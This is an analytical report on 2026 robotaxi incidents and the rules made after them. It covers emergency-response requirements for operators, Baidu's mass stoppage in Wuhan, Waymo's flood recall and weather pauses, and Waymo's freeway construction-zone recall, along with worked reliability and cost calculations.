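The operator has two main duties. First, it must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, and officials standing next to a car must be able to reach remote staff by voice in the same time. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that the person who answers must know the car's situation. Second, when an official draws an emergency geofence around an area and sends it to the operator, the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a breach may lead to a restricted or suspended permit.

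The telephone rule would have saved the dispatchers a lot of time. On 20 December they called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. If Waymo had answered each call in 30 seconds, they would have waited about a quarter of an hour in all.

However, a quick answer does not get the car moved, and the rule sets no time limit for recovery, which was the slow part. City staff asked Waymo at 5:28 pm to move the car that had stopped the ambulance, and at 5:55 they had to call again to ask when its field team would arrive. AB 1777 lets emergency officials move a car themselves, which might have been faster, but firefighters did this at the substation when they would rather have been fighting the fire.

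The fire near Grant Avenue is the best test of the geofencing rule, because the city sent similar instructions that evening. It sent "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire unit. A dispatcher who called about the car was on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by 5:34. Whether that would have helped depends on when the car arrived, which the city's account does not specify. The instruction would have kept the car out if it had not yet reached the area. It would have done little if the car was already stopped at a dark signal waiting for advice, because the car would not have crossed the junction without an answer.

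Officials could also have drawn the boundary around the whole blackout area. At 3 pm, such an order would have forced Waymo to withdraw its cars three hours earlier than it did. At 5:30 pm, it might have made matters worse. Suppose each of the 1,000 imaginary cars has to cross four dark junctions to get out, and the cars ask for help at 5% of these crossings, making 200 requests. If the cars leave over half an hour, the eight assistants can clear 240 requests in that time and nobody waits long. If they all try to leave within ten minutes, the assistants can clear only 80 in that time, and the last car waits another 15 minutes. For a large area, parking the cars at once and bringing them back in waves, as Waymo did, is safer than ordering them all out.

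The rules therefore help most in a local emergency when the cars are still working. They limit how long a firefighter waits for an answer, but neither the DMV's summary nor the Assembly's lists a limit on how long a car waits for one. SFMTA's request dealt more directly with the cause. It had asked for operators to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in exercises with the city.

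New reporting rules will also miss most events of this kind. Operators must now tell the DMV when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But a car counts as immobilised only if somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away. At most about 60 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would qualify. The CPUC's own reports include the others, but Waymo still claims that data is confidential.

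The rules faced their first large test three days after they took effect. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic around the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). A telephone line could not have freed the cars with flat batteries. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency centre. The mayor then asked the state to make companies prove, before they deploy, that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports. A bill in Congress would require response plans and a 24-hour hotline nationwide, according to KQED (2026).

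In May 2026, while Waymo was expanding, the CPUC's staff asked it how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting the disruption and its messages to passengers. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the larger service area on 14 August. The staff ruled the protest out of scope because the DMV is responsible for the safety of the cars on the road.

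## Baidu in Wuhan, 2026: a whole fleet stopped by one failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a city in central China, some of them on elevated highways. Wuhan's police attributed the stops to a "system failure". The cars probably all depended on something that had stopped working, whereas Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout had queued for a limited number of remote assistants. Neither Baidu nor the authorities had published the cause by early September.

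Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, has its largest Chinese fleet in Wuhan, with more than 1,000 driverless cars according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The reported stops therefore involved about a tenth of the fleet. The fault may have affected only some of the cars, or others may have stopped at the kerb or in depots, where nobody counted them.

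### The evening of 31 March

Police received their first calls about blocked roads at 8:57 pm and sent officers out with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars had stopped a little earlier. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a woman named Zhou, who got in at about 8:30 and whose car stopped a little over ten minutes later, and a man named Lu, who said at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours. Both were on elevated roads. Their cars were on separate trips but stopped within minutes of each other, which suggests a shared cause.

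The count of at least 100 comes from a traffic police officer in a video that the Shanghai news outlet The Paper published. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, the officer said the doors would open but that some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Lu was on the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides.

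Both had trouble getting help. Lu's video shows the car's rear screen repeatedly cutting off his calls. He reached customer service through an ordinary phone hotline, was told a specialist was coming, waited nearly an hour and then called the police. Zhou tried the emergency contact in the car and the customer service line in the app for a long time before anyone answered, and nobody had come after an hour and a half. Passing traffic police rescued her.

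A third passenger pressed the SOS button after ten minutes, and an agent answered within seconds, told him there was a network fault and let him get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a repost of an article from the newspaper Consumer Daily. An overloaded call centre or an unreliable connection would explain why the help line worked for some passengers and not for others.

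Accounts differ on how Lu got off the road. City News Service reports that officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm and escorted him away. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Lu as saying that the car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system finally responded. If Wang's version is right, the car could still drive and had spent up to two hours in a live lane without a mechanical reason.

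Police reported no injuries, but Wang notes that videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped cars. No source gives the number of collisions or their speeds.

### What police confirmed and what others inferred

Early on 1 April, the police called the system failure a preliminary finding. This finding rules out very little, because a "system" could be a data centre, a radio network, a digital map or the cars' own software. The next day, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. On 23 July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily had found no explanation by 5 September.

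The press mostly attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers. The best evidence is from Baidu's own messages. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, a recorded message in it gave the reason as a "network issue", and the agent who spoke to the third passenger said the same. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site iFeng, presents the lost cloud connection as the established cause and adds that it triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre in which the cars stopped where they were, but it cites nobody for this.

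A lost connection is the most plausible explanation, but it rests on two short messages and an expert's inference, and the third passenger's experience complicates it. His screen reported an abnormality in the "driving system", and his SOS call went through, so his car probably had a working mobile signal. If the connection did fail, the fault was more likely in Baidu's servers or software than in the mobile network.

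### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components that would otherwise fail separately. Duplicate parts give little protection if they share whatever failed. The following invented figures show why such a failure is easy to overlook.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, independently of the others. The fleet then averages one stop every ten hours. Suppose also that something every car uses has a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of developing a fault that stops all 1,000 cars at once.

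| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops per hour | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Typical event | One car, every 10 hours | 1,000 cars, about every 11 years |
| Probability that 100 or more cars stop in a given hour | About 1 in 10²⁶⁰ | 1 in 100,000 |

The shared fault raises the average number of stops by only a tenth, but it accounts for practically all the risk of a mass stop. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of a component's failures the beta factor, which here is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. An operator that judged its fleet by stops per car would hardly notice the shared fault.

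Long experience on the road does not help much either. When 1,000 cars drive for an hour, the operator gains 1,000 car-hours of evidence about independent faults but only one hour of evidence about the shared fault. In this example, the operator has a 92% chance of going a year without a mass stop. According to Singh, Baidu said that its cars had driven more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver. That distance is weak evidence about what happens when the central service fails, although it is good evidence about how one car handles traffic.

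Baidu had seen smaller signs of the problem. According to FintecDaily, several cars stalled and caused a jam in Wuhan in July 2024, and a map fault interrupted the service that August. A map that every car uses is also a shared component, so a fault in it can affect the whole fleet.

The number of stopped cars also affects how long recovery takes. If ten crews need half an hour for each car, they can clear 20 an hour. They could easily handle the independent faults, but they would need five hours to clear 100 cars and more than two days to clear 1,000. If Baidu had sized its recovery service for single breakdowns, one would expect long waits like Zhou's and Lu's.

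### Leaving the lane without a connection

A driverless car uses its connection to receive bookings, map updates and remote assistance, and to let the operator monitor it. It steers and brakes with its own computers, so losing the connection need not stop it from driving. Designers still have reason to make it stop soon, because without a connection nobody can help it with a difficult junction or speak to its passengers. Zhu thinks the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. ISO 23793-1 recognises stopping in the lane as a minimal risk manoeuvre, but this makes sense mainly for a car that cannot safely stop somewhere better.

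To pull over without a connection, a car needs sensing, steering and braking, as in any pullover. It also needs an accurate position and a stored map of places to stop, because an elevated road may have no shoulder. All of these must work without a reply from a server. This rules out less obvious dependencies too, such as a login that the car has to renew before its software will start a new manoeuvre.

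The car also needs a rule for when to treat the connection as lost. At 60 km/h, it travels 167 metres during a ten-second dropout in a tunnel, and a car that stopped at every dropout would itself be a danger. A sensible rule would let the car drive on for a short time, then make it leave fast roads, and finally make it park.

A rough calculation shows how much risk a car takes by driving on without help. Suppose the next exit is 2 kilometres away, the car slows to 40 km/h, and it normally needs a remote assistant once every two hours. It reaches the exit in three minutes, with about a 2.5% chance of meeting a problem on the way that it cannot resolve alone. Of 100 such cars, two or three would get stuck, compared with all 100 if they stopped immediately where they were.

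Passengers need help that does not rely on the failed service. An SOS button could place an ordinary telephone call through a different network, then call the public emergency number if the operator did not answer. Zhou's car had advised her not to open the door. That advice was reasonable on an elevated road, but it left her dependent on an emergency line that took a long time to answer.

### Updates, networks and servers

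An operator can also make it less likely that so many cars fail together by staggering updates, sending new software to a few cars first and to the rest only if those run well. In a fleet of 1,000, if 100 cars run the new software for 24 hours, they accumulate 2,400 car-hours. A fault that stops a car on average once in 1,000 car-hours would then have a 91% chance of showing up before the other 900 received the update. Staggering does not protect against a fault that appears only on a particular date, such as a security certificate that expires on every car at midnight.

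A second mobile network helps less than it seems to. Suppose that each network is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, and that the operator's central server is down 0.01% of the time. With one network, the car is cut off for about 9.6 hours a year. With two, it is still cut off for about 53 minutes a year, almost entirely because of the server. An analyst whom Wang interviewed therefore wants operators to reassess redundancy in the cars, the backend and the communication links together.

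The operator could also split the fleet among ten groups of servers that share no software or equipment. If each group fails as often as the single server did in the earlier example, one of the ten will fail about every 14 months, instead of every 11 years. But each failure will stop 100 cars rather than 1,000, and ten crews could clear them in an evening.

| Shared fault | Staggered updates | Second mobile network | Separate server groups | Pullover that works offline |
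|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update | Limit the stop to the first cars | No help | Little help | Works if the update left it intact |
| One mobile network fails | No help | Prevents the stop | No help | Cars leave the lane |
| Central server fails | No help | No help | Limit the stop to one group | Cars leave the lane |

The cause of the Wuhan failure has not been published, so nobody outside Baidu and the investigation can say which of the first three measures would have worked. The offline pullover is the safest choice because it helps with nearly every fault that leaves the car able to drive.

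### The freeze on new permits

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that all driverless taxis in Wuhan had stopped taking orders. The national response came later that month and is known only from unnamed sources. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 29 April, three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told them to carry out full reviews of their own and strengthen safety monitoring. China also stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to another city. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

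The freeze did not apply to existing services. Baidu's two main Chinese rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their cars were operating normally. Chinese regulators had taken the same measure in late 2024, withholding approvals for several months to calm protests by Wuhan residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs.

Permits have since resumed city by city. The industry review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times, again carrying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. One of the first new permits went to Momenta. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company had a licence for road tests in Shenzhen. By late October, the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

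Baidu's own cars came back more slowly. Wuhan residents saw some on the streets from early July, a few with safety drivers. In August, users could book rides in suburban districts, though in one district no car accepted the orders. FintecDaily's industry sources describe the restart as a trial on simple commuter roads that avoids the busy centre and the main roads. This scope restriction makes a mass stop less harmful but no less likely.

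### A mandatory standard from 2027

China published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It will take effect on 1 July 2027 as a condition for market access, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The ministry had put a draft out for comment in February, before the Wuhan outage, so the standard is not simply a reaction to it. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a Baidu company was among the drafters.

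Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told the state news agency Xinhua that a minimal risk manoeuvre at Level 4 is meant to bring the car to rest in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). Under the guidance to the UN rules, the car should also stop in a safe location, but Sun's wording is more specific about other road users. A car that could still drive but stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road would clearly not meet this aim.

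The iFeng column describes a provision in the June draft that bears even more directly on Wuhan. It requires the driving system to respond reasonably with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. If the final text keeps the provision, manufacturers will have to show what their cars do when the connection is cut, which is fairly easy to test on a closed road.

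Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, says in City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* that any update affecting automated driving control must pass a safety validation that includes road tests. Releasing updates in stages would still be worthwhile, because it limits the damage from faults that those tests miss.

A draft revision of the road traffic law, which had its first reading on 25 August, would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic offences that a car commits while its automated system is active, unless they can prove that the system was not involved. That would presumably cover an illegal stop on a highway. Baidu changed its terms of service, effective 18 August, to list network faults and communication failures among the known risks that a passenger accepts by booking, but the drivers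 behind the taxi have not agreed to those terms.

### Stopping growth or stopping cars

In the example of 1,000 cars, a freeze on permits keeps the next mass stop from involving 1,500, but the probability of one stays at 1 in 100,000 an hour. Only withdrawing the cars from service or removing the weakness lowers that probability. Withdrawal was therefore the right response in Wuhan, because the cars had failed together for reasons nobody had explained, and any of them could have stopped in the same way the next evening.

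The case for withdrawal is less clear for Baidu's cars in other cities and for its rivals. Withdrawing every robotaxi in China would have punished companies whose cars had not failed and taken a service away from their passengers. But other fleets may also depend on a central service, and a freeze on growth does not show whether their cars can leave a lane without that service. The regulators could have given each operator a few weeks to demonstrate that its cars can do so, by cutting the connection to a test car on a closed road, and suspended only the fleets that failed. It is not publicly known whether the cities' reviews included such a test.

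The freeze did have advantages. It was quick to impose, left passengers no worse off, and gave every company a reason to finish its review. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts it with the United States, which has no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles and introduced no federal regulation after Waymo's blackout. A freeze makes most sense while a fleet is growing fast, because the operator's recovery crews and call centres may not be growing with it.

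The suspension's weakness was that nobody published the conditions for lifting it. Amazon's grounded delivery drones had returned to service only after the FAA approved changes that addressed a stated problem. In Wuhan, the cars returned without a published cause or a description of the repair. Baidu may well have fixed the fault, and the authorities may have checked, but without those details other cities and operators cannot learn from the repair.

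## Waymo and flooded roads, 2026: limiting trips by weather and map

When Baidu's taxis returned to Wuhan, they kept to simple suburban roads in all weather. Waymo has tried a more difficult restriction in the United States, keeping its cars off certain roads only when those roads are likely to flood. It tightened these limits on 20 April 2026, after an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and Waymo needed most of the following Friday to recover it, according to Government Technology. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) reports that another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier.

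Waymo described the defect in a notice dated 6 May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, nearly the whole fleet.

### Why slowing down was not enough

A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2,000 kg car with an underside of 8 square metres and 15 cm of ground clearance floats when the water is 40 cm deep, or 25 cm above its underside. The tyres lose most of their grip before that, and a current can push the car sideways. Slowing down for a puddle reduces the risk of skidding on a film of water, but in deep, moving water it only keeps the car in the current for longer.

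A car has to tell a shallow puddle from a flooded dip while it still has room to stop. At 40 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 49 metres. From that distance, a sensor two metres above the road views the water at an angle of little more than two degrees, and the puddle and the dip can look much alike. A detailed map could help, because the surface of standing water is level. If the map shows that the road drops 60 cm below the point where the water begins, the water is about 60 cm deep at the lowest point. This method works less well for flowing water, and it cannot detect whether the flood has washed away the road underneath.

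A car that stopped for all water would brake for puddles on every wet day, often with traffic close behind. That may be why Waymo's cars could slow down and continue, but the company left the field for the defect's cause blank in its notice.

### What the interim remedy changed

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its cars' maps to stop them from operating at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to be flooded. In the notice, Waymo called this an interim remedy and reported that it was still developing the final one. In describing the interim remedy, Waymo did not mention how a car judges water or what it does when it reaches some.

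Much of the press coverage blurred this difference. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026) compares the recall to a smartphone patch. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* refers to a failed software patch in its headline, though the article later describes the restrictions correctly. Ferrell (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, wrongly says that the cars were leaving city streets altogether. The word "update" is not wrong in itself, since new maps and limits have to be sent to the cars, and NHTSA uses it too. But if Waymo had changed how its cars judge water, a second car in a flood would show that the new judgement was also faulty. With a scope restriction, it shows that the restriction failed to keep the car away, and that the car then had to rely on software with a known defect.

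### From a forecast to a closed road

Such a restriction needs a source of warnings, a threshold, a map of flood-prone roads and a rule for trips already under way. The general method is clear enough, although Waymo did not disclose its thresholds or list of roads in the notice.

The warning can come from a forecast, an official alert or a measurement. Forecasts give the earliest warning but are the least precise. Official weather stations are often at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ from those in the city's Sunset district (Waymo, 2022). Waymo therefore uses its own cars as weather stations. They can detect drizzle that the local weather radar misses, which lets the company map rain in finer detail. Rain measurements don't show how much water is on the road, however, because that also depends on slopes and drains.

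A threshold determines when a weather warning leads to a restriction, such as closing a road when rain exceeds a certain rate. A rain limit for Amazon's delivery drones can apply to the whole flight, but a road restriction can be more selective because a storm that floods an underpass may leave a hilltop street passable. The map has to mark underpasses, creek crossings and other low stretches so that the routing software can treat them as closed while rain exceeds the threshold.

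Cars already on the road may finish their trips, take another route or park. The right choice depends on how much time is left. Suppose rain from one hectare of paved ground runs into an underpass with a floor of 500 square metres, and the drains can carry away 25 mm of rain an hour. If 50 mm falls in an hour, half of it collects in the underpass, where the water rises 50 cm an hour and reaches 30 cm after 36 minutes. If Waymo detected the heavy rain and closed the underpass after 15 minutes, a car would have 21 minutes to get through or go elsewhere.

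Suppose that leaves block half of the drains' capacity. The same rain then fills the underpass to 30 cm in 24 minutes, so the car has only nine minutes left. Even 20 mm of rain an hour, which clear drains would handle easily, floods it to that depth in two hours. A threshold based on rain alone can therefore become wrong from one week to the next as the drains' capacity changes.

### Atlanta, one month later

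On 20 May 2026, more than 2 inches (51 mm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that debris had clogged storm drains and that the water completely covered several ordinary cars. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for about an hour. Waymo said this was the only car it had to recover, and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

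One of those others was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes her account. Her car got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed and stood in the water for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily, and an agent had to reverse it again. A human driver finished the trip, which took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

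Waymo says the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory. This probably explains part of the failure, but the company calls such alerts "just one of the inputs". Its cars were driving through the rain and, according to Waymo, can measure it. Either the threshold was too high for this storm, or Waymo acted on the measurements too slowly, or the flooded streets were not on the map. The last is quite possible, because the restriction concerned faster roads and the recall covered only those. Published accounts do not give the speed limits of the streets where Knudsen's car got stuck.

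Her account also suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio, where the car had detected the water and slowed down. If her car did enter at normal speed, it may not have detected the water at all, in which case an instruction to stop at detected floods would not have helped. The church car park also shows a gap in the rule for trips under way. A car usually reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over, but in a flood it needs high ground, so the map must show where it can safely wait as well as where it must not drive.

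### Pauses in six cities, and later in California

Waymo then went further and suspended service in entire cities. San Antonio had been without rides since April. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta after the flood, and on 21 May it announced pauses in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. Riders in Atlanta could book again on 27 May. Waymo said it had resumed rides in every city where it had paused them, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution article that reported this described San Antonio as still paused.

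The pauses continued when the winter storms reached California. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes an earlier pause, on Christmas Day 2025, which the table includes.

| Start of pause | Place | What prompted it | Waymo cars already in trouble in the flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Official flash flood warning | None reported |
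| April 2026 | San Antonio | Car swept into a creek | Yes |
| 20–21 May | Atlanta | Cars stuck in a flash flood | Yes |
| Late May | Austin, Dallas, Houston, Nashville | Mainly forecasts of storms | None reported |
| 18 November | San Francisco Bay Area | Flooded streets | Yes |
| 23 November | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecasts and very high tides | None reported |
| 1 December | Los Angeles | Storm and forecast | None reported |

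On 18 November, Waymo monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before stopping service at about 11 am. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five cars still got stranded, by the mayor's count. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour while other drivers honked, until remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane. As when Cruise's fleet was halved in 2023, reducing the number of cars did not change how each one behaved.

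Five days later, Waymo paused service before the storm arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause after several days of talks with the mayor and ended service at 4 am on a Monday. By then, the forecast was for less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. The city still worried about tides, which can flood low streets even without rain.

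Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy by early December 2026. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to submit one in an amended report. Waymo did file a software remedy for the construction-zone problem that led it to pause freeway rides in May. For floods, it has apparently relied on restrictions and pauses for more than seven months.

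### Twenty dry days for each flood

An operator that pauses service based on forecasts must decide how often to close on days when no road floods. Suppose it can choose between two thresholds for closing service across a city for a whole day. The cautious threshold closes service on 90% of flooded days, but also on 20 dry days (days without flooded roads, even if it rains) for each flooded one. The looser threshold closes service on 60% of flooded days and on three dry days for each flooded one. Over ten flooded days, the results are as follows.

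| | Cautious threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded days caught | 9 | 6 |
| Flooded days missed | 1 | 4 |
| Dry days closed | 200 | 30 |
| Share of closures on flooded days | 4% | 17% |

The cautious threshold catches three more flooded days and closes service on 170 more dry ones, or about 57 for each additional flood. Let H be the average harm from running the service on a flooded day, and C the cost of closing it on a dry day. Ignoring the cost of closing on the flooded days themselves, the cautious threshold is better if

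H > 57 × C.

Real figures give an idea of C. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo was serving 11 cities before the May pauses, so the average city has about 6,500 rides a day, and closing for 57 days would cancel about 370,000. If each cancelled ride costs somebody $5 in money and inconvenience, catching one more flood costs about $1.8 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million. If deaths were the only harm, the cautious threshold would be worthwhile only if a missed flood had at least a one in seven chance of killing someone.

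After the missed flood in Atlanta, one car had to be recovered and several were delayed, but nobody is known to have been hurt. This is thin evidence that the looser threshold is better, and the car in San Antonio could easily have had a passenger.

To decide, an operator would need to know how many cars encounter floodwater on a missed day, how many drive into it, and how often someone is inside. It would also need to know what riders do when service closes, because a needless closure creates its own safety risk if they drive themselves through heavy rain. The operator would have to estimate the 90% and 60% rates from past storms, by checking which of them each threshold would have caught. Ten floods would usually be enough to distinguish the two thresholds, though a single city may take years to have that many. A threshold that catches 60% of floods would catch nine or more out of ten only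 about 5% of the time.

A good map improves the options more than a better threshold does. Suppose the cautious threshold closes only the exposed roads, that this affects 10% of rides, and that those roads include 80% of the places that flood. If each flood is in one place, the restriction catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of floods, and the cars will still meet the other 28%. On its 200 dry days, it cancels as many rides as 20 full closures would. The looser threshold applied to the whole city is worse on both counts, because it catches only 60% of floods and requires 30 full closures.

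### Avoiding the water or coping with it

Waymo (2019) described in a blog post how a father teaching his children to drive asked them each winter how to drive on ice, and they answered together, "We don't!" There is a good argument for avoidance, because a car kept away from deep water does not have to measure it, and its engineers do not have to prove that it would cope. Waymo could also impose the restriction within a day, while the software remedy has taken more than seven months so far.

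However, avoidance protects a car only from floods that somebody predicts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, and the company did not answer. A weather restriction would not help there, because there would be no bad weather to trigger it. A threshold based on rain would also miss unusually high tides, but tide tables predict those long in advance, so an operator only has to include the tables among its warnings.

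Pausing service in bad weather also takes it away when some people need it most. During the Los Angeles storm, Waymo parked its cars while Uber offered free rides to and from shelters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Transport Topics, that a pause is the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". Parked cars can't collect data on driving in heavy rain, and Smith expects that Waymo will need more of it, probably from a lot of driving with people supervising or at the wheel.

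Smith is right about the long term, but a car can cope with a flood without crossing it. A car that stops short of water it cannot judge, then turns round or backs away, would avoid most of the danger. This is much easier than estimating whether the car can get through, and the car in San Antonio had already done the first part. The drawback is that more cars would stand in the road. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that blocked junctions in November, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. It is unclear whether Waymo had made them less likely to enter it.

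If a car reliably stops and backs out, a missed flood is less harmful, so H falls and the operator can accept a looser threshold. The operator still needs to restrict trips, because a storm could otherwise stop many cars at once and overload the remote assistants, as the San Francisco blackout did.

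## Waymo's freeway service: withdrawn, restored and barred

In 2026 Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in May, restored them in the summer after a software update, and stopped them again in November, when California barred them. These pauses could end only when somebody decided that the cars would stay out of closed lanes. Most of Waymo's flood pauses ended when the storm had passed, which is much easier to judge.

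Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo gives this chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a defect notice that the company filed in June and amended on 2 July. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. The notice doesn't say when the restrictions ended, but a month later Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways.

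On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco that month, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and then felt the car speed up. He told his fiancée that they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

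The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all four areas where it offered them. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a formal recall on 8 June, when the cars had already been off the freeways for almost three weeks. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver.

### Two causes and two kinds of remedy

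Waymo named two causes, which could act together or separately. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Cones along a closed freeway lane can stand 30 metres or more apart, far enough for a car to pass between them. A person understands that a line of cones closes the whole lane, but software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle may detect an empty lane with a few objects at its edge.

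The second cause can put a car in a closed lane even if it has recognised the cones. Planning software typically gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. If a lorry drifts towards the car, staying in the lane might have a penalty of 8 and moving between the cones a penalty of 5, so the car moves over. Waymo did not specify which hazards its cars were avoiding. The obvious correction is to raise the penalty for entering a closed lane, but raising it too far creates a new danger, because an empty closed lane is sometimes the best way to avoid a crash.

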